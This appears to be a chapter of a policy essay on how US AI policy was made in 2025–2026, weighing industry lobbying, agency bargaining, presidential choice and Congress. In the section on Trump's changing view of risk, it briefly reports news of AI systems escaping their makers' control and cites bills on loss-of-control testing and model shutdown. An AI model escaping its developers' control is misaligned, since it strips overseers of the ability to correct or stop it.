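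In the general election the networks mostly avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from election filings that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races by late October. The largest amount spent on such a race, $4.8 million, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

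Backing candidates in safe seats also makes a committee's record look better than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Election results are an incomplete measure of influence, though. White thinks much of the crypto committees' power over Congress comes from legislators' fear of becoming a target, and the filings don't show when a legislator drops a bill out of fear.

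Some donors are also hidden. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises reporting by The Intercept that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's total gifts to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors at over $180 million. The centre, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, also argues that earlier spending on Trump's incoming administration brought clear "returns" in policy. But donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so a favourable decision after a donation is weak evidence that the money caused it.

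### People who move between firms and government

The revolving door between firms and government could give firms influence without any lobbying, because officials may bring an industry's assumptions and investments with them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Craft Ventures, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Sacks, Kratsios and Marco Rubio signed the introduction to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Fortune (2025) described an event at which the hosts of a technology podcast discussed the plan with Kratsios, Huang and Vice President JD Vance, himself a former venture capitalist. Sacks regularly co-hosts the podcast.

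In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks held 449 investments in companies with ties to AI while advising on AI policy. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules. The White House had given him waivers to work on AI policy despite his remaining holdings.

These interests justify scrutiny, but they do not show what Sacks would have recommended without them. He described himself as taking a middle road, according to Fortune, while Andreessen wanted faster development with minimal regulation. Trump also chose Sacks knowing his views, so Krasner's argument about appointments applies. If a president picks people who share his outlook, their former employers may explain where he found them better than they explain the policy. The chip dispute also suggests that an official's former business is a limited guide to his position,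 since Lutnick and Bessent both came to government from running financial firms and took opposite sides.

People also leave government to work for industry. The three lobbyists named in Microsoft's filing had between them worked for Senator Amy Klobuchar, Senator Mitch McConnell and the Justice Department. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of the revolving door in the articles they studied, six American, three British and one French. In four of them, officials still held a stake in a company while in office.

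The best-known French example is Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. Late in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France opposed binding rules for the kind of model Mistral builds. But the French government hoped for a national AI champion, so it had reason to oppose the rules whether or not O lobbied for it.

The European evidence suggests that firms influenced details. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Birhane and colleagues report that officials weakened the code of practice for general-purpose models at each stage of drafting, with industry taking part, until protections for human rights became optional. But the Act itself placed binding duties on the makers of such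 models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for deregulation in October 2025, but she may have been responding to Europe's slow growth as much as to the industry's complaints.

### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan is the best opportunity to compare what firms asked for with what a government wrote. The White House invited proposals in February 2025, received 10,068 comments, and released the plan in July. Dinesh compared the plan with the submissions of seven large AI companies. The table adds positions from *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a larger study of the same comments.

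| Issue | What firms asked for | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Google and Amazon: federal law that overrides state rules | Less federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules |
| Data-centre permits | OpenAI: exclusions from environmental review; Meta: a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act | New exclusions from review; a possible nationwide permit |
| Open models | Meta and IBM: support for models that anyone can download | A "supportive environment" for open models |
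| Model testing | Amazon: support for research on testing; Anthropic: tests required by law if models pose critical security risks | Federal research and guidance on testing |
| Export controls | Google, OpenAI and Meta: looser controls; Anthropic: tighter controls | Stronger enforcement |

Dinesh infers influence from these similarities, arguing that they cannot be a coincidence because the law obliges agencies to consider comments. That obligation applies when an agency makes a binding rule, but the Action Plan was a statement of policy, so nothing required officials to answer the comments or even read them all.

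The timing is a bigger problem. Trump had ordered the removal of barriers to AI in January 2025, before anyone submitted a comment, so the administration and the firms already wanted much the same thing. An invented calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that firms did or did not influence a provision. If they did, it would match their request 95 percent of the time. If they did not, it might still match 80 percent of the time, because the administration favoured deregulation anyway. A match then raises the probability of influence from 50 percent to only

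0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent.

If officials would have thought of an unusual detail by themselves only 10 percent of the time, finding it in both a firm's proposal and the plan raises the probability that the firm influenced the plan to about 90 percent. Meta's proposal for a nationwide data centre permit is therefore better evidence of influence than the plan's general opposition to red tape. However, the Army Corps of Engineers already issues such permits for other kinds of construction, so officials may have thought of it themselves. Even if Meta's suggestion was the source, it would have influenced only how the government sped up building, which it had already decided to do.

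The plan's support for open models cannot be traced to any one company, because several advocated them. Carvão and colleagues found that IBM, Intel and the internet company Cloudflare all argued for openness, and OpenAI wrote that the country needed both open and closed models. This weakens Dinesh's conclusion that Meta probably had a heavy influence, which he based on the claim that no other leading AI company discussed the subject.

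Export controls are Dinesh's main example of industry losing. But Anthropic had asked for tighter controls, so the plan matched one firm's position and went against those of three others. The plan was also a poor guide to what the government did next, since H20 sales to China resumed the same month.

Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments by type of organisation and general outlook, and read 45 of them closely. They found that firms disagreed about export controls, testing and openness, largely according to their business models. They published in June 2025, a month before the plan, so they could not test whether any comment changed it. A good test would score every request, including those left out of the plan, and compare the results with what the administration had promised before February.

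A coalition organised by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, announced that the plan "is written by Big Tech interests" before the White House had published it. The coalition may have been right about who had access to the drafters, but it could not yet know what the drafters had written.

### What firms know and agencies do not

Bendor and Hammond counted expertise among the sources of an agency's influence, but in AI the firms hold much of that expertise. A developer knows how it trained a model, what the model did in internal tests and what the company plans to release next. An official may learn these things only if the company decides to share them.

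Congress depends on the industry in a similar way. The great majority of participants in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight represented the technology industry (Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*).

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many. Firms therefore do not seem to use their information advantage in public comments. But a count of citations would miss a company's unpublished knowledge of its own models, which is what officials most need from it.

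The government depends on AI firms' cooperation in its voluntary programme for testing AI models, which began in 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, has a key role in the programme and wants access to "all" models, but in August its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Companies can refuse to take part, so the NSA has to persuade them. The same month, the White House was working with AI firms on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

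Bendor and Hammond thought a president could limit an agency's influence by consulting several independent sources, but they did not consider that those sources might all rely on the same company. If the NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House staff all learn about an AI model from the company that built it, their three briefings may amount to one source. An agency that could examine every AI model itself would have an advantage over both the firms and its rivals in government, which gives the NSA a bureaucratic reason to want access as well as a security one.

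Firms also depend on the government. Tucker reports that technology companies were suggesting ideas to keep their federal contracts flowing, and the government could withhold those contracts. It can also compel firms to hand over information, as when the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 over possible violations of consumer protection law. The evidence so far shows that officials need the firms' cooperation, but not that firms have used this need to change a decision. If firms have that power, one would expect officials to drop tests that companies resist and to leave participation voluntary even after a company refuses.

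### Rival explanation or more players

AI and chip firms often fail to get the policies they want. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the 2026 midterms, and the government tightened its chip rules that month despite Nvidia's interest in overseas sales. Firms also oppose one another, so an analyst who cites "industry influence" can predict little without saying which firm will prevail.

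Allison's model has room for AI and chip firms, since his 1969 article counted spokesmen for interest groups among the occasional players in a government's bargaining. The prediction that a player's position depends on its seat may even fit companies better than cabinet secretaries. Meta, for example, had released its models openly and asked the government to support open models. But Anthropic's call for compulsory testing is harder to derive from its business. Perhaps a safety-minded company acted against its commercial interest, or perhaps a large company wanted rules its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. An analyst who can choose between these explanations after the fact is again fitting the model to the outcome.

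To avoid this, a model that includes firms would have to state beforehand when they will win. One way is to specify whether a firm needs an ally inside the government. If firms are only additional players, they should succeed mainly where an agency with formal power takes their side, and fail where every important agency opposes them. If their influence is a rival explanation to bureaucratic politics, they should succeed even against the agencies, by persuading the president directly or because officials need what the firms know in order to act.

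Nvidia's record fits either account, since the company had both direct access to Trump and an ally in Lutnick. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is slightly more useful for telling the two accounts apart. Lutnick could delay the restrictions, but he could not stop them without the president's support. At least for chip exports, firms seem to be unusually well-placed advocates rather than a separate cause of policy, and their success seems to depend on what the president will accept.

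## Presidential priorities, ideology and Congress

On many AI questions, the president has acted more directly than he did on chip exports, by issuing orders, dismissing officials or moving work between offices. None of these actions requires the agencies' agreement. Congress can refuse to pass the laws a president wants, and it controls what agencies spend. If the president and Congress decide most AI policy, bargaining among agencies explains only the details.

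### One order and two presidents

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. It also gave dozens of agencies AI tasks. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he told agencies to find and undo anything done under it that hindered American dominance in AI.

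When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the departments had the same legal duties as the week before and mostly the same career staff. An analyst could have predicted the revocation from the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal the order, but not from the agencies' missions.

Presidential choice easily explains the end of Biden's executive order on AI, since a president can revoke such an order with a signature. Less changed where agencies had already built something. The 2022 chip controls stayed in force, and the Commerce Department kept its new centre for testing AI models. In April 2025 the White House budget office rewrote Biden's instructions on the government's own use of AI, but the new version still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish lists of their AI systems. Agencies may have defended these arrangements, though nobody has published evidence of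 a dispute, or Trump's staff may have had no objection to them.

### Who tests the models

Imbrie forecast in 2019 that career experts would lead on AI safety, and the testing centre's history is one way to check this. The centre opened under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The 2026 name includes Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

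The centre was struggling by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

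Critics quoted in the story fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention. In both views, the centre's influence depends on the White House, which is not what Imbrie expected.

Career experts may still matter, but in a different agency. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It lets the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outsider can catch a mistake. The NSA has plenty of technical staff, so Imbrie's forecast partly holds, although the president chose which experts would have influence.

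A supporter of the bureaucratic politics model could describe all this as a turf war that the NSA won against Commerce. Without evidence of who drafted the June order, what Commerce asked for, and whether Trump had a preference before the two agencies made their cases, that description only restates the outcome.

### Trump's changing view of AI risk

On 14 September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. That month he also asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November,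 according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Based on ideology, one would have predicted that a Republican president hostile to regulation would impose no binding safety rules on American AI developers. That was correct in September and remained so in late November, but ideology would not have predicted the task force or the change of tone. Nor does ideology predict policy on chip exports, where some Republicans want free trade and others want to deny China the technology.

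Party is a worse guide to the positions of individual legislators. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes how Republicans divided in the days after Trump's posts. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to set rules first and Congress perhaps to write some of them into law later. Senator Josh Hawley had a bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control.

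Events explain some of the change. The Associated Press links the September pact to alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, but most of those reports came out before Trump's "hoax" posts, so they preceded both his dismissal of the risk and the request that companies deal with it. Public opinion explains the softer tone more clearly. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, less than a month before the midterm elections, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast. An analyst could have predicted from this that Trump would sound more cautious, but not that he would choose the intelligence director to run a task force.

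Trump's words also changed more than his policy did. He signed the June order on testing models three months before he called the risk a hoax. The order, the September pact and his November remarks are all consistent with a president who will accept voluntary or secret precautions but not public, binding ones. That description comes after the fact, and his response to a bill from Congress mandating testing would be a better check on it.

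### Pre-emption of state AI laws

Trump and the largest technology companies both wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, but by December 2026 Congress still had not passed a statute to do so. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican Senator Ted Cruz wrote a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, with only Senator Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

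The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had pressed senators to pass the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 of the 27 Republican governors argued against it. Lutnick endorsed the ban, but federal agencies otherwise had little part in the debate.

The opposition was less solid than the vote suggests. Days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the ban, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version. After she withdrew her support and the deal collapsed, Cruz himself voted with the other 98 senators.

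The prediction that officials' positions depend on the offices they hold does rather well here, though for officials outside the federal government. Governors and attorneys general defended the powers of their own offices, many of them against their party's president. Ten Republican governors did not sign the letter, so office alone did not determine who signed. Still, it explains the opposition of the 17 who did better than party does.

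Republican leaders in Congress were circulating new pre-emption language by November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt failed too, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows what the agencies did next:

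- The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

Here the agencies were doing what the president wanted, and no one has reported that they bargained over it. The FTC is formally independent, but Trump had dismissed its Democratic commissioners in 2025. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law this way.

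Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original. The federal threat may have contributed to the change. But Colorado's legislators had postponed the original law in 2025, before the task force existed, so they already had doubts about it.

The leading AI bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their first draft in June. The bill would require the largest developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from adding their own requirements in areas such as incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan called for a version that would let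 stricter state laws stand.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Someone who knew only the midterm results could have guessed the direction of Trahan's change. Knowing the views of the Commerce Department or the FTC would not have improved the guess.

Pre-emption therefore also counts against explaining policy by the president's preferences alone. Trump's preferences correctly predicted the executive order, the lawsuits and the FTC's statement, but they would also have predicted a statute, which Congress did not pass while his party controlled both chambers.

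### Chip bills and the Nvidia hearings

Congress has pushed the president in the opposite direction, towards tighter export controls. In July 2026 legislators moved three bills on chip controls into the annual defence bill, prompting a protest from Beijing (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, did not back the bills until 3 December, the day he questioned Jensen Huang in public. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last legislator whose approval the bills needed, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

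The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, which the administration licenses case by case. The ban would therefore prevent a further concession without reversing the one Trump made in December 2025. In early December legislators were still seeking his approval, which suggests they did not want to pass the controls over his objection.

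At the hearing, senators of both parties attacked Nvidia. Katie Britt, a Republican, called Huang's case for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable", and another Republican, Pete Ricketts, wanted to subpoena the company's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Cameron (2026, *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony*) describes the dispute as one between the White House and both parties in Congress. Neither party affiliation nor the industry's election spending would have predicted this dispute well.

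The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 12 November that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. By 5 December he had few allies left in his own party, but Trump appeared to be standing by him, according to the CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick Prepares for Pivotal Nvidia Hearing* (2026). Congress can make it harder for a president to keep a subordinate, but the president still decides whether to do so.

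### Influence without a law

Allison counted legislators, like interest groups, as occasional players. That understates their position, since Congress creates agencies, funds them and decides which one gets a new task. Three of the bills before Congress in September 2026 would each make a different department responsible for AI safety. Obernolte and Trahan chose Commerce, which Trahan said would keep the work in public view and out of the "national security apparatus". Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy. A third bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut models down. Whichever bill passes will set the action channel and so determine much of the later bargaining.

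Legislators can also change what an agency does without passing a law. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that Congress seldom monitors agencies routinely and mostly waits for others to complain. The Megaspeed affair followed this pattern. An official who expects a complaint may change course before any hearing. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) that the FTC's choice of cases tracked the views of its Senate oversight subcommittee, even though the subcommittee seemed to give the agency little attention.

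This kind of influence is hard to disprove. If Commerce tightens a rule before a hearing, an analyst can attribute the change to fear of Congress, and if it doesn't, the analyst can say the threat was too weak. The November chip rule is just as hard to attribute to Congress, because other departments were pressing for it too. Nvidia told senators that it had created new compliance posts and a tool for locating its chips, but it had commercial and legal reasons to do so anyway.

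The testing centre provides a cleaner test of whether congressional oversight matters. In August members of Congress, which the president's party controlled, began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Their questions had no visible effect, and by November it had not resumed. The president will be the same after January, but the questions will come from Democratic chairs with more power over the centre's budget. If oversight matters, the centre can be expected to start publishing again or at least explain why it stopped.

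### When agencies cannot do what the law requires

Some AI policies fail without anyone opposing them. Two executive orders by Trump and the AI in Government Act, adopted in 2019 and 2020, required agencies to plan for AI, disclose how they used it and hire people who understood it. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) reviewed the three texts line by line. In October and November 2022, they searched public records for evidence that agencies had done what each line required.

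Researchers could verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of 45 requirements. About 88 percent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so. Roughly half had published no list of their AI systems, including some agencies that demonstrably used machine learning. Because the search covered only public material, agencies may have met some requirements without publishing evidence. An unpublished list would still not comply, however, because the order required agencies to make the lists public.

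Neglect was the norm among agencies with very different missions, and it continued from Trump's first term into Biden's. Bargaining explains this pattern poorly, because if agencies had been protecting their interests, we would expect only those with something to lose to resist. Lawrence and colleagues blame missing expertise, weak leadership, too few staff and vague instructions. They cite an estimate that government hired less than 2 percent of new machine-learning PhDs in 2020, while industry hired 60 percent.

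The organizational process model fits better, because agencies do what they have routines and staff for, and in 2020 few had either for AI. The same study cites research on 22,000 regulations, which found that vacant posts and heavy workloads held back even the rules that presidents cared about most.

Later audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines agencies for Congress, suggest that performance improved unevenly. In December 2023 it found that 20 of 23 large agencies had reported AI uses, about 1,200 in all, but that only five of the 20 had supplied complete information. In September 2024 it found that agencies had met all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it checked in Biden's order. Most of those requirements applied to White House offices and central management agencies, which were working to short deadlines from a president who was paying attention,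 so the finding is little evidence of how the rest of the government performed.

An observer can often tell whether an agency was unable or unwilling to act by what ended the delay. New staff, money or clearer instructions should fix a lack of capacity, while a change in who has the most influence should end a refusal. Commerce listed Megaspeed within weeks of the November confrontation, so it had already been able to act. The testing centre is harder to classify. A shortage of money and the lack of a permanent director could explain why it tests few models, but publishing a finished report costs very little, so they do not easily explain a delay in releasing one.
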